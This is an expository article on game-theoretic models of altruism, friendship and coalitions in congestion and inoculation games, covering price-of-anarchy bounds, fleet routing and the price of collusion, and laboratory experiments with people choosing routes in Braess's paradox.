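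Firms that started at the unstable equilibrium would probably not suffer this loss. A little altruism makes each firm want to produce less, and at an unstable equilibrium a firm's best reply to a small cut by its rival is a larger cut of its own. Output would therefore keep falling until the firms reached the stable equilibrium. The new unstable equilibrium has a higher output than the old one, and nothing pushes the firms towards it.

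However, Milchtaich shows that even in a symmetric game with a single symmetric equilibrium, players can get higher payoffs if they are selfish than if they care mildly for each other, and higher still if they resent each other. His stability condition has to be the static one, because stability under the replicator dynamics, a standard model in which successful strategies spread, does not prevent altruism from making everyone worse off.

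### Stability in congestion games

In nonatomic games with rising marginal costs, the potential has a single minimum, so every equilibrium is stable. This is why a higher common weight never increases total delay in these games. In the same 2021 paper, Milchtaich corrected a limit that Chen and colleagues had given for polynomial latencies. As the degree grows, the worst ratio approaches 1/(α(1 − ln α)) rather than 1/α. At α = 0.1, the limit is about 3 instead of 10.

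The guarantee also holds for a few large players if they can divide their traffic among several routes, as a haulage company can. Dividing traffic helps because each player can shift a little at a time. With linear latencies, all equilibria for a given weight have the same total delay, which never rises as the weight goes from −1 to 1. In an example with three players on a ring of roads, the total delay is 11.4 at a weight of −1, 9.7 for selfish players, and 9, the optimum, at weights of one third or more. The guarantee can fail with some curved latencies. The two firms are an example, since a market is also a shared resource from which each user gains less as use grows.

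Players who must send everything by one route cannot make small changes, so the gradual version of Milchtaich's result does not apply to them. The global version does apply, and it tests an equilibrium against every other state. In the two-driver game from the last section, with detours of an hour and a half, full altruists are in equilibrium when both take the long way. If both switch to the direct routes in turn, the first move adds half an hour to the total delay and the second removes three and a half hours. The movers gain on balance, so this equilibrium is not globally stable. The direct routes are globally stable at every weight from 0 to 1.

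If equilibria pass the global test, more altruism never makes them worse. But an equilibrium can fail the test, as the long way does, because the test averages over the players who move, while each altruist considers only its own switch.

Milchtaich identified a condition, flow monotonicity, under which this gap disappears. It must be possible to get from any state to the traffic pattern of any other by changing one player's choice at a time, with the number of users on each resource moving only towards its final value. Every equilibrium then minimises the potential. If marginal costs also never fall with use, a higher common weight never raises the total delay, and full altruists always reach the optimum.

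For drivers with the same start and destination, the condition holds on networks where every route has a road that no other route uses, on Braess's network, and on chains of such networks. It can fail on other series-parallel networks. Suppose two drivers each make a trip with two legs. Each leg has a fast road that takes x² minutes when x drivers use it and a slow road that takes 3x minutes. A bypass around both legs takes 5x minutes. If each driver takes one fast road and one slow road, without sharing any, their trips take four minutes each. Sending one driver down both fast roads and the other down the bypass would cut the total from eight minutes to seven. Neither driver switches at any weight from 0 to 1, because any switch by one driver alone lengthens that driver's trip and saves the other nothing.

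## Altruism towards friends only

The altruists of the earlier sections give every other player the same weight, but most people care more about their friends than about strangers. *Social Context Games* (Ashlagi, Krysta and Tennenholtz, 2008) models this by adding to an ordinary game a graph that links friends and a rule for combining a player's own cost with its friends' costs. Suppose a player has a delay of 4 minutes and its two friends have delays of 2 and 9 minutes. Under the sum rule, the player tries to reduce the total of 15 minutes. Under other rules, it considers only the lowest of the three delays (2 minutes), only the highest (9 minutes), or only its own rank among them (second).

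Games with these rules do not always have a pure equilibrium. Bilò, Celi and colleagues (2011), in *Social Context Congestion Games*, studied whether one exists in linear congestion games and in games where the users of a facility split its cost. In the 2013 journal version, they determine exactly which friendship graphs guarantee a pure equilibrium under the sum, best-off and worst-off rules. With linear delays and the sum rule, every graph guarantees one.

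The reason is similar to the one in the last section, since two players who share a resource with a linear delay slow each other equally. If players i and j each give the other's delay a weight of w, both act as if this harm were 1 + w times as large. The potential function therefore adds up every player's delay when alone and the harm between each pair of players, with that harm multiplied by 1 plus the pair's w.

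Bilò proved that a pure equilibrium always exists if friendship is mutual, meaning that the weights between each pair of players are equal, and no player weighs a friend's cost more than its own. He also found two three-player games with no pure equilibrium, one with unequal weights and one in which a player gives its own cost no weight. Hoefer and Skopalik, in *Social Context in Potential Games*, characterise the potential games that keep an exact potential whoever the players' friends and enemies are.

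### Friends on crowded machines

The simplest case in which friendship does harm has four players and two machines, and the delay on each machine equals its number of users. Selfish players always split two and two, which gives the optimal total delay of 8. Suppose one player, Ann, is friends with the other three, who are not friends with each other. Ann is alone on one machine and her friends share the other.

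Each friend has a delay of 3. By joining Ann, a friend would cut its own delay to 2 but raise hers from 1 to 2. It gives her delay the same weight as its own, so it has no reason to move. Ann does not want to join the other three either. The total delay therefore stays at 10, although any one of the three could lower it to 8 by moving. The move would save an hour for each of the two players left behind, but the mover ignores this because they are strangers.

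In *The Price of Civil Society*, Buehler, Goldman and colleagues proved that, on identical machines that everybody can use, the total delay in the worst equilibrium with friends is at most 5/4 of that in the worst selfish equilibrium, and that this bound is tight. They call this ratio the price of civil society. Its worst-case value is larger in less uniform games. It is 14/11 for two machines of different speeds and 34/25 for two identical machines with jobs of different sizes, and it can reach the number of players with arbitrary convex delays.

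Altruism towards friends only can increase total delay even when each player is a tiny part of the crowd, which does not happen when everyone shares one altruism weight. Suppose a large crowd is split into three groups containing half, a quarter and a quarter of the people, and everyone is friends only with the people outside their own group. Each machine's delay, in hours, equals the fraction of the crowd using it. If each group has a machine to itself, the total delay is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/16 = 3/8, compared with 1/3 for an even split. A member of the large group who moved would save a quarter of an hour but add a quarter of an hour in total to the delays of friends on the new machine, so there is no net benefit. Members of the smaller groups have even less reason to move, since they would not reduce their own delay. The ratio is therefore 9/8, and Buehler and colleagues show that no large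 crowd has a higher ratio on identical machines.

The harm disappears if any two friends of a player are also friends with each other, so that players form separate circles of friends. If one machine then has at least two more users than another, some circle has more members on the fuller machine than on the emptier one. A member of that circle gains by moving, because it saves time itself and speeds up at least as many friends as it slows down. Real social networks lie between this case and Ann's. With two machines, Buehler and colleagues report that the ratio is at most 10/9 if more than 7/11 of the pairs who have a friend in common are friends themselves.

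### Any pattern of weights

In *Inefficiency of Games with Social Context*, Anagnostopoulos, Becchetti and colleagues (2013) let each player i care about each other player j with a separate weight of zero or more. If a player may care more about a friend than about itself, equilibria can be arbitrarily bad. If no player does, they prove that the price of anarchy of linear congestion games is at most 7. The bound falls to about 4.24 when each player uses one resource and all resources have the same delay function.

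Bilò found the exact figure for pure equilibria, which is 17/3, or about 5.67. Take a resource whose delay equals its number of users, with x users at the equilibrium and y at the optimum. In the worst pattern, a player's friends are all on the resources it would have to join, and none are on those it would leave. Each of the y users would then meet a delay of x + 1 on arrival and would also count one unit of harm for each of the x users already there. For all whole numbers x and y,

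5y(2x + 1) ≤ 17y² + 2x².

Summing over all resources shows that five times the equilibrium's social cost is at most 17 times the optimal social cost plus twice the equilibrium's, so the price of anarchy is at most 17/3. For uniform full altruists, the left-hand side also includes the reduction in cost for the x − 1 players whom each mover leaves behind, and the price of anarchy is only 3. The increase from 3 to 17/3 comes from players who count the harm to friends but ignore the reduction in cost for strangers.

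Anagnostopoulos and colleagues get a bound of 7 because they bound the selfish and friendly parts of each player's cost separately. Their bound also covers players who choose at random or keep adjusting their choices, and Bilò left open whether the price of anarchy for such players is higher than 17/3. The 17/3 bound holds for these players too, because Bilò's inequality satisfies the smoothness condition of Anagnostopoulos and colleagues with λ = 17/5 and μ = 2/5.

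Bilò's worst case arises even with ordinary mutual friendships, where players give friends a weight of 1 and strangers 0, and each player uses a single resource. Friendship may also make the best equilibrium worse, whereas a uniform altruism weight improves it. With mutual weights, Bilò puts the price of stability between 1.71 and 2, compared with 1.58 for selfish players.

The damage can be greater in other games. When machines run their shortest jobs first, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy is at most about 7.5 if the machines differ only in speed, and about 23.3 if each job can take a different time on each machine. For the auctions in which search engines sell advertising slots, their upper bound is 2(n + 1) with n bidders, compared with a small constant for selfish bidders.

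### The inoculation game

Friendship looks far more useful in a game about computer viruses. Each of n players is a node in a network and can buy protection at price c. A virus then starts at a random node. If that node is protected, no one is infected. Otherwise the virus spreads along the links to every unprotected node it can reach, and each infected player loses L. A player in a connected group of k unprotected nodes is infected with probability k/n, so its expected loss is kL/n. Here c lies between L/n and L.

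A selfish player therefore buys protection when its group would otherwise have more than t = cn/L members. This can make the total loss much larger than necessary. Suppose ten players form a star, with one centre linked to nine leaves, and c and L are both 10. If nobody buys protection, everybody is infected and the total loss is 100. Nobody gains by buying protection, because its cost equals the loss from infection. If only the centre were protected, the total would be 10 + 9 = 19. On a star with n players the ratio of these totals is about n/2, and on any network it is at most n. DiCicco, Poskanzer and Reichman (2023), in *Inoculation strategies for bounded degree graphs*, prove a tight bound of order √(nΔ) on the price of anarchy in networks where no node has more than Δ links.

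### The windfall of friendship

Meier, Oswald and colleagues (2008), in *On the Windfall of Friendship*, studied players who also care about their neighbours in the network. Each player minimises its own cost plus F times the total cost of its neighbours, where the friendship factor F lies between 0 and 1. The windfall of friendship is the social cost of the worst selfish equilibrium divided by that of the worst equilibrium among friends in the same game, so a value above 1 means that friendship helps. Meier, Pignolet (who published the earlier paper as Oswald) and colleagues (2011) extended this work in *On the Windfall and Price of Friendship*.

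In a complete graph, where everybody is linked to everybody else, F is the same as the altruism weight α. If k players are unprotected, the total cost is (n − k)c + k²L/n, which is lowest at k = t/2. At an equilibrium, k is a whole number between

(t − 1)/(1 + F) and (t + F)/(1 + F).

When n, c and L are all 10, t is also 10. Selfish players leave up to ten nodes unprotected, for a total of 100. With F = 1/4, eight are unprotected and the total is 84. With F = 1/2, there may be seven, for a total of 79. With F = 1, there are five, for a total of 75, which is optimal. The windfall at F = 1 is therefore 4/3, and Meier and colleagues prove that it never exceeds this on a complete graph.

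On a star, protecting only the centre is optimal and is an equilibrium at every F. There may also be bad equilibria in which the centre and k − 1 leaves are unprotected. The leaves are content if k is between t − F − 1 and t − F, and the centre is content if k + F(k − 1)² is at most t. In the earlier star with c = L = 10, any F above 1/64 makes the centre buy protection, so the total cost in the worst equilibrium drops from 100 to 19.

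More friendship can undo this gain. The table shows the total cost of the worst equilibrium for the same star, with ten players and L = 10, but with a protection cost of 3.25. In the last column, each player divides F equally among its friends, so the centre gives each leaf a weight of F/9.

| Friendship factor F | Each friend has weight F | F divided among friends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.75 | 31.75 |
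| 1/8 | 12.25 | 31.75 |
| 3/4 | 30 | 30 |

Selfish players can end up with the centre and two leaves unprotected, each with an expected loss of 3. At F = 1/8, the centre protects itself for the sake of the two leaves, and then no leaf needs protection. This does not happen at F = 3/4, because all but one of the leaves protect themselves to spare the centre. The centre then has only one unprotected neighbour, so it no longer finds protection worthwhile. When F is between 1/16 and 1/4, the only equilibrium is the one in which only the centre is protected. Meier and colleagues prove that for any number of players above three, there are games in which the windfall shrinks as friendship grows.

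They also report that the windfall never shrinks if a friend's weight falls as the number of friends rises. The last column is consistent with this, but the gain there is only about 6 per cent. Two leaves go unprotected only when F is at most 1/4. The centre then gives each of them a weight of at most 1/36, which is too little to make it buy protection. At higher F only one leaf goes unprotected, so the centre has even less reason to buy protection.

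### Can friends do worse?

Friendship can make the worst equilibrium worse, although Meier and colleagues state as a theorem that it never does, on any network and for any F up to 1. Their claim does hold on complete graphs and stars, where it follows from the formulas above.

Suppose 110 players face a virus, and protection and infection each cost 110. A player in a connected group of k unprotected players expects to lose k. Ten of the players are hubs, each linked to the same ten leaves, and the other 90 have no links. Selfish players buy no protection, because each expects to lose at most 20 without it. The total expected cost is 20 × 20 + 90 = 490, which is the lowest possible.

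Now let F be 1, and suppose all ten hubs are protected. A hub counts its own 110 plus 1 for each of its ten leaves, a total of 120. Without protection, it would be in a group of 11 with its leaves and would count 11 for itself and 110 for them, a total of 121. Every hub therefore keeps its protection, and nobody else wants to buy any. This equilibrium costs 1,100 + 10 + 90 = 1,200, almost two and a half times the selfish total.

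To prove the theorem, Meier and colleagues start from an equilibrium among friends and let the players who would selfishly prefer to drop their protection do so. They show that the first such move raises the total cost, then assume that further moves raise it more. Here the first hub to drop its protection raises the total cost by 1. The second lowers its own cost by 98 and raises that of the other members of its group by 11, so the total falls by 87. Each hub buys protection only because the other nine have it, like the two drivers who kept each other on the long way. Players who cared fully about everybody would be stuck in this equilibrium too.

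### Settling down among friends

Selfish players in the inoculation game all have the same threshold t, and they always reach an equilibrium if they revise their choices one at a time. Friends in the same unprotected group may disagree about whether to buy protection, because they have different neighbours to consider. The 2008 paper left open whether every network has an equilibrium among friends. The later version contains a potential function for some simple ring-shaped networks. In simulations on Kleinberg graphs, which have short chains of acquaintance like those in real social networks, friends typically took longer to settle than selfish players. Meier and colleagues call this delay a price of friendship.

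Finding the lowest-cost or highest-cost equilibrium is NP-hard for every F from 0 to 1. Suppose protection costs 1, and an unprotected player expects to lose 2/3 if alone and 4/3 in a pair. Then, at equilibrium, no two unprotected players are linked, and every protected player has an unprotected neighbour. The lowest-cost equilibrium protects the smallest set of players that touches every link, and finding such a set is a classic NP-hard problem.

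### Two baselines

The windfall of friendship and Bilò's 17/3 seem to conflict, partly because they measure different things. Meier et al. compare friends with selfish players in the same game. Bilò and Anagnostopoulos et al. compare friends with the optimum and report the worst ratio over a class of games. The rise from 5/2 for selfish players to 17/3 does not by itself show that friendship harms anyone in a particular game, because the worst game for friends may not be the worst for selfish players. A windfall above 1 can also occur when the outcome is far from optimal. In the star with F = 3/4, the windfall is 1.06, but the players' total cost is still 2.4 times the optimum.

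The choice of baseline does not fully explain why these results differ, because the games also leave different amounts of room for improvement. The price of civil society compares the same two equilibria as the windfall, with the ratio inverted, so Ann and her friends have a windfall of 4/5. On identical machines, selfish players already reach the optimum, so friendship cannot improve the outcome. In the inoculation game, the social cost of selfish play can be many times the optimum, which leaves much to gain.

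Concern for friends also has different effects in the two games. Protection never harms anybody else, so in the inoculation game a player who cares about its neighbours always has at least as much reason to buy it as a selfish one. This helps where selfish players buy too little, but does harm in cases like the ten hubs, where they rightly buy none. A player who changes machines speeds up some players and slows down others, and if it considers only its friends, it may see only the harm. Buehler and colleagues also point out that in the inoculation game the virus spreads along the friendship graph, so an unprotected player's first victims are its friends, whereas on the machines friendship is unrelated to who shares a machine. A player's friends may all be on the machine that it ought to join.

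## Coalitions and fleets that count only their own members

A delivery company that picks the routes of all its vans tries to minimise their total delay and ignores everybody else's. Its vans act like drivers who care fully about each other and not at all about strangers, except that one dispatcher moves them all at once. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* likewise interprets coalitions as groups whose members are completely altruistic towards each other and indifferent to everyone else. Internet providers that route their customers' packets and operators whose software agents share a set of machines are also fleets in this sense.

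Most fleets can divide their traffic among several routes. If a fleet has xᵢ of the x units of traffic on a road, adding one more of its vehicles there increases the fleet's total delay by ℓ(x) + xᵢℓ′(x), which is the vehicle's own delay plus the extra delay for the fleet's other vehicles on that road. A selfish driver counts only ℓ(x), while a full altruist counts ℓ(x) + xℓ′(x).

### Equal fleets

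Suppose k fleets of equal size share Pigou's roads. They all split their traffic in the same way, so if the narrow road carries x in total, each fleet has x/k on it. One more vehicle there adds x + x/k to its fleet's total travel time, while one more on the wide road adds 1. At equilibrium the two are equal, so the narrow road carries k/(k + 1) of the traffic, as it would if every driver had an altruism weight of 1/k. The social cost is 3/4 with one fleet, 7/9 with two, 13/16 with three and about 0.92 with ten.

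Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses (*The Impact of Oligopolistic Competition in Networks*, 2009) showed that equal fleets with the same start and destination minimise a potential on any network. Each road contributes xℓ(x) plus k − 1 times the integral of ℓ from 0 to x. The sum is k times the potential Φ of drivers with a common weight of 1/k, so the results for common weights carry over. Splitting the traffic among more equal fleets never lowers the total delay, and with k fleets the delay is at most k times the optimum, however steep the latencies are. With linear latencies, Cominetti and colleagues bound the ratio of total delay to the optimum by 4k²/((k + 1)(3k − 1)), which is 16/15 for two fleets and 1.16 for four.

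### One fleet among independent drivers

Suppose a single fleet controls half the traffic on Pigou's roads and everyone else drives independently. The independent drivers all take the narrow road. The fleet adds vehicles there until 1/2 + 2xᵢ = 1, where xᵢ is its traffic on the narrow road, so it splits its vehicles evenly between the two roads. The social cost is (3/4)² + 1/4 = 13/16, between the optimum of 3/4 and the selfish equilibrium's cost of 1. A fleet of the same size that cared about everybody would send all its vehicles down the wide road and reach the optimum.

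The independent drivers gain more from the fleet than its members do. Their trips take 45 minutes instead of an hour, while the fleet's vehicles average 52.5 minutes because half of them still take the full hour. A fleet of any size f up to 1 puts half its vehicles on the wide road, which saves each outsider f/2 hours and its own members f/4 hours on average.

### When mergers cannot slow traffic

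Ara Hayrapetyan, Éva Tardos and Tom Wexler introduced the price of collusion in 2006 to measure how much harm coalitions can do. Huang's *Collusion in Atomic Splittable Routing Games* defines it as the worst ratio of the social cost at an equilibrium after players form coalitions to the social cost at an equilibrium before. A value of 1 means that coalitions never raise the social cost.

Hayrapetyan and his co-authors proved that when independent drivers form fleets on parallel roads open to everyone, total delay never rises if latencies are convex. Coalitions of indivisible jobs can raise the total on such roads or machines, but they at most double it. Umang Bhaskar, Lisa Fleischer and Huang extended the first result to series-parallel networks with one start and one destination. Altruists who care about everybody can slow traffic slightly on these networks, as the five-road example showed,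 so fleets that care only about their own members are safer in this respect.

Huang proved that merging existing fleets never raises total delay if all fleets have the same start and destination, latencies are linear, and the network is "well-designed", meaning that no road loses traffic in the optimum as total traffic grows. Series-parallel networks are always well-designed when latencies are convex.

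His theorem covers more than mergers. For any two ways of dividing the same traffic among fleets, total delay is no higher under the first if, for every i, its i largest fleets together control at least as much traffic as the i largest under the second. Moving customers from a small fleet to a larger one therefore never increases total delay on these networks. On Pigou's roads, two fleets with 90 and 10 per cent of the traffic have a social cost of 0.7525, compared with 0.778 for two equal fleets. Equal sizes are the worst case for two fleets, so on these networks the social cost with two fleets of any sizes is at most 16/15 times the optimum.

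Cominetti and colleagues show that, with linear latencies and a common start and destination, the price of anarchy is at most (4 − H)/(3 − H). Here H is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares, which competition authorities use to measure concentration. Although the bound rises as the market becomes more concentrated, it is too loose to be a good guide to whether a merger would slow traffic. At H = 1 it gives 3/2, but a single fleet that controls all the traffic routes it optimally, so the true price of anarchy is 1.

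Huang's conditions are necessary, though the losses in his counterexamples are tiny. One is a Braess network where one fleet has 2.4 units of traffic and six have 0.1 each. When the six merge into two groups of three, the total delay rises from 75.09 to 75.12. The other has three parallel roads with latencies 20x + 5000, x² + 500 and x¹¹, and fleets of 200, 20.9 and 0.1 units. Merging the two smaller fleets raises the total delay by about 6 units in 1.56 million. In both cases the merging fleets also end up with slightly more delay. Huang left open whether fleets formed from independent drivers can do harm when everyone has the same start and destination.

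### Mergers that hurt outsiders, or the fleet itself

The losses are larger when drivers have different destinations or routes. Suppose two units of traffic leave one town and three leave another. Each town has its own road, and both can use a shared one. With x units of traffic on a road, the latency is x hours on the first town's road and on the shared road, and 2x hours on the second town's road. If everybody drives independently, every trip takes two hours and the total travel time of 10 is optimal.

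Now the first town's drivers form a fleet. An extra vehicle on their own road slows only the fleet, but one on the shared road mostly slows drivers outside it, so the dispatcher moves about a quarter of the fleet to the shared road. The fleet's average trip falls to 1.70 hours, but every trip from the second town now takes 2.36 hours, and the total rises to 10.5. In the version Cominetti and colleagues studied, the second town's drivers also form a fleet, and the total is 4.7 per cent above the optimum.

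A fleet can also harm itself. In another example from Cominetti and colleagues, two groups of one unit each can use a shared road that takes x hours when it carries x units. The first group's alternative takes 1.9 hours and the second group's takes 2.8. If all drivers choose independently, the shared road carries 1.9 units and every trip takes 1.9 hours. If the second group becomes a fleet, it moves a tenth of its vehicles to its longer road to speed up the rest. Drivers from the first group take their place, just as selfish drivers replaced the altruists in the three-road example. The shared road still takes 1.9 hours, and the fleet's average trip rises to 1.99 hours.

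The fleet would do better to keep all its vehicles on the shared road, but it would have to commit to this in advance, because its dispatcher, taking the other drivers' routes as given, sees a gain in moving a few off it. Cominetti and colleagues point out that a navigation service that minimises its customers' total delay is such a fleet, so a driver might lose by joining one, though they expect this to be very rare.

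| Who forms the fleet | Total delay | Fleet's average trip | Outsiders' average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the traffic on Pigou's roads | 1 → 0.81 | 1 → 0.88 | 1 → 0.75 |
| The first of the two towns | 10 → 10.50 | 2 → 1.70 | 2 → 2.36 |
| The group with the 2.8-hour alternative | 3.80 → 3.89 | 1.90 → 1.99 | 1.90 → 1.90 |

Outsiders gain when the fleet moves traffic off a road they use and lose when it moves traffic onto one. In the last row, the fleet moves traffic off a road, but other drivers replace all of it, so nobody gains.

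Steeper latencies increase the harm. In the last example, suppose the shared road has latency xᵖ, the first group's alternative takes 2^(p/2) hours, and the fleet's alternative takes 1 + 0.293p times as long as that. Forming the fleet then multiplies the fleet's own delay by about 1 + 0.17p and total delay by about 1 + 0.086p, so total delay roughly doubles at p = 12. The price of collusion therefore has no upper limit when latencies can be arbitrarily steep.

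### How far from the optimum fleets can be

With linear latencies, any number of fleets of any sizes stay within 3/2 of the optimum, on any network. The proof is short because a fleet can shift its traffic a little at a time. Let fleet i have xᵢ on a road at the equilibrium and yᵢ in the optimum, with totals x and y. Shifting slightly towards the optimum cannot lower a fleet's cost, so the sum over all roads and fleets of

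(ℓ(x) + xᵢℓ′(x)) · (yᵢ − xᵢ)

is at least zero. On a road with latency x, this expression adds up over the fleets to xy − x² plus the sum of the terms xᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ). Each of those terms is at most yᵢ²/4, so together they are at most y²/4. Hence, summed over all roads, x² is at most xy + y²/4, and

xy + y²/4 ≤ y² + x²/3

for all x and y. The social cost is therefore at most the optimum plus a third of itself, which means at most 3/2 times the optimum. Fixed delays do not change the result.

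Cominetti and colleagues also give a sharper limit for K fleets, (3K + 1)/(2K + 2). This is 7/6 for two fleets and 5/4 for three, and with more than five it exceeds 4/3, the price of anarchy for independent drivers. Earlier papers claimed that fleets could never do worse than independent drivers. The example with the 2.8-hour road disproves this, because its total travel time is 3.89 at equilibrium and 2.9 at the optimum, a ratio of 1.34.

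The limit of 3/2 cannot be improved. Suppose very many internet providers each own three links and have 2.5 units of traffic to send. A packet can cross its own provider's three links, four links that belong to other providers, or a satellite connection that takes 12 milliseconds. The delay on each link, in milliseconds, equals its traffic.

If each packet took its fastest route, all packets would stay on their own provider's links and take 7.5 milliseconds, for a total of 18.75 per provider. When providers choose the routes, each sends one unit over its own links and spreads 1.5 units over other providers' links. Every link then carries three units, so packets on their own provider's links take 9 milliseconds and the others take 12, for a total of 27 per provider. Moving a packet back to its own provider's links would save that packet 3 milliseconds but slow the provider's other traffic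 on the three links by 3 milliseconds in total, so the provider would gain nothing. The optimum is 18 per provider, with two units on the provider's own links and half a unit sent by satellite.

Here every provider is 44 per cent worse off than if it had let its packets route themselves. Each one routes its own traffic efficiently given what the others do, which pushes traffic onto the others' links.

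As latencies get steeper, the upper bound on the price of anarchy rises faster for fleets than for independent drivers. Cominetti and colleagues' bounds for fleets are 2.56 for quadratic latencies and 7.83 for cubic ones, compared with 1.63 and 1.90 for independent drivers. Their method gives no finite bound for degree four or higher. Tobias Harks tightened the bounds for curved latencies in 2008, and Huang credits Tim Roughgarden and Florian Schoppmann with finding the exact price of anarchy for these games.

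Fleets also break the guarantee that selfish traffic never does worse than an optimal routing of twice as much traffic. Suppose a shared road has no delay with up to one unit of traffic and takes an hour with more. The 0.9 units of independent drivers can use it or a private road with no delay, and a fleet of 0.2 units can use it or a two-hour road. If all the independent drivers use the shared road, it has room for only half the fleet. The fleet's total delay is 0.2 hours whether it sends the other half by the two-hour road or puts all its vehicles on the shared road. A planner would put the independent drivers on the private road, and there would be no delay even with five times as much traffic.

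A toll designed for independent drivers overcharges a fleet, which already takes into account the delay it causes its own vehicles. Cominetti and colleagues show that the optimum is an equilibrium if each fleet pays only for the delay it causes other fleets, (x − xᵢ)ℓ′(x) per vehicle at the optimal traffic. A small fleet then pays more per vehicle than a large one on the same road. If the authority must charge everyone the same, a toll of half the full harm, xℓ′(x)/2, lowers the limit on the price of anarchy for linear latencies from 3/2 to 4/3.

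### Coalitions of whole players

In atomic games, each member of a coalition must use a single route, but the coalition can reassign several members at once. With linear latencies, such coalitions always reach an equilibrium, because the potential function for mutual friends also works here, with a weight of 1 inside a coalition and 0 outside it. When a coalition reassigns its members, the potential changes by exactly as much as the coalition's joint delay. Dimitris Fotakis, Spyros Kontogiannis and Paul Spirakis studied how to compute equilibria among coalitions in these games.

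A smoothness argument bounds the price of anarchy for coalitions. Suppose each coalition in turn switches all its members to their routes in the optimum while the others stay put. On a road whose delay equals its number of users, with x users at the equilibrium and y in the optimum, the coalitions' costs after these switches add up to at most y² + xy. This is at most 1.81y² + 0.31x², so the price of anarchy is at most 1.81/(1 − 0.31), or about 2.62. It is also at least 2.5, the price of anarchy for selfish players, because a selfish player is a coalition of one. In the worst case, coalitions therefore do only slightly worse than selfish players, and better than full altruists who each move alone, whose price of anarchy is 3.

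### Equilibria that withstand group moves

Players might also coordinate without belonging to a permanent coalition. *Bridging the Gap Between Central and Local Decision-Making* (2024) attributes the inefficiency of congestion games to two causes: agents follow their own interests, and they decide locally, without coordinating. Researchers have studied the first cause far more.

An older idea is the strong equilibrium, in which no group of players can change their choices so that every member gains. Pigou's selfish outcome is a strong equilibrium because any group that speeds up the narrow road has to send some members down the wide one, where they still need an hour and gain nothing. A fleet can make this move because it needs only its total delay to fall. Coordination therefore doesn't help on Pigou's roads unless the players also care about each other or can compensate those who take the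 wide road.

Altruists who move alone have the opposite problem. The two drivers who kept each other on the long way would leave it if they could switch together. A larger version of their game shows how big such a group has to be. Suppose many full altruists are arranged in a ring, and each has a direct road whose travel time in hours equals its number of users. Each can instead take the next driver's direct road and then a detour of d hours. If everybody takes the long way, each trip takes 1 + d hours, compared with one hour if everybody takes their own direct road.

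Suppose m neighbours switch to their direct roads together. They save md hours of detour, but the last of them meets a driver who has not switched, and each delays the other by an hour. The switch therefore lowers the total only if md is more than 2. If groups of up to m drivers can coordinate, a detour of 2/m hours still keeps everyone on the long way, and the total is 1 + 2/m times the optimum. This ratio is 3 for drivers who move alone, 2 for pairs and 1.2 for groups of ten.

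## Experiments with people choosing routes

The earlier sections took the altruism weight as given and worked out where traffic would settle. Experimenters instead observe which routes people settle on and try to infer how much they care about others. In the usual design, students at separate computers each pick a route in every round. They are paid a fixed sum minus the cost of the trip, so delay costs them real money. They cannot talk, but after each round they learn what their own trip cost and sometimes what everyone else's did.

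Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues (2009), in *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks*, tested Braess's paradox with groups of 18. Each of the two routes had one stretch that cost each player 10 points for every player using it, and one with a fixed cost of 210. Nine players on each route is an equilibrium, with a cost of 300 each. When a free link joins the midpoints, the only equilibrium has all 18 players using the link, with a cost of 360 each. Each group played 40 rounds on one network and 40 on the other, and the order made no difference. Choices varied a lot from round to round. On average, though, players moved slowly towards the equilibrium with the link, even though they earned much less there.

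Even mild concern for others would have kept some players off the link. When all 18 use it, a player who goes back to an old route raises their own cost by 30 and lowers the cost of each of the other 17 players by 10, or 170 in total. Anyone with an altruism weight above 3/17, or about 0.18, would therefore switch. If everyone had a weight of one half, eight players would stay on the old routes and the average cost would be 311.

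The game has since become a standard test. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) adapted it for language models in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*. Gisches and Rapoport (2012), two members of the original team, extended it with human players in *Degrading network capacity may improve performance*. They mention an earlier experiment with groups of 10, 20 and 40 that strongly supported the paradox, and several others in which the effect was weaker but still significant.

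### More routes and less information

Gisches and Rapoport worried that players might spot the equilibrium too easily on a network with two symmetric routes. They had 180 University of Arizona students, in ten groups of 18, choose among four routes. Each route had one stretch with a fixed cost of 130 and one whose cost rose with traffic. Two free links were then added, creating two new routes. At equilibrium, each player's cost is 190 without the links. With the links, everyone uses the new routes at a cost of 240. Players received 290 points a round minus their costs, so the links cut equilibrium earnings from 100 points to 50.

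Each group played 60 rounds with the links and then 60 without. Twelve rounds drawn at random counted for pay, and the average player earned $15.57 on top of a $5 fee. Without the links, the groups were close to equilibrium from the start. With the links, groups that saw everybody's choices had nearly nine of their 18 players on the old routes in the first round and between two and three in the last.

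If the players had all ignored the new links, they would have averaged 100 points, the highest average possible. In the last ten rounds with the links, they averaged about 55, which is much closer to the selfish equilibrium than to the optimum, though not quite at the equilibrium.

The experiment also varied what the players knew. Half the groups saw all route choices and payoffs after each round, while players in the other half learned only about their own route. With the links, the fully informed groups earned less, an average of 57 points a round compared with 63 for the other groups. Full information can help selfish players cooperate in a repeated game, because they can see who breaks an arrangement and respond by going back to selfish play. Here, though, the informed groups learned to use the new routes faster, so their earnings fell sooner. The difference in earnings had mostly disappeared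 by the last ten rounds.

In *Choice of routes* and this experiment, players chose complete trips in advance. *Route vs. segment* compares this with having players choose one stretch at a time and receive information on the way. Traffic converged quickly to the equilibrium in both conditions, on a network too complicated for ordinary users to analyse.

### Two roads

Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007), in *Commuters route choice behaviour*, had groups of 18, mostly law and economics students in Bonn, choose between two roads for the same trip 200 times. Travel time with n drivers on a road was 6 + 2n minutes for the main road and 12 + 3n for the side road. In each round, players earned 40 points minus their travel time, and each point was worth 1.5 pfennigs. At equilibrium, twelve drivers take the main road and six the side road, and everyone earns 10 points.

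Six groups learned only their own travel time after each round, and six also learned the time on the other road. The average number of drivers on the side road was 5.98 in the first six groups and 6.06 in the other six. Both averages are close to the selfish equilibrium of six drivers, while the optimum has seven.

This result is weaker evidence about altruism than it seems. At the equilibrium, a driver who leaves the main road loses 3 points, and the other drivers gain only 4 in total. Drivers who give other people's points less than 3/4 of the weight they give their own would not switch, so a group in which everyone gave strangers half weight would settle at the same equilibrium as a selfish group. The group also had little to gain, since it earns 180 points a round at the equilibrium and 181 at the optimum.

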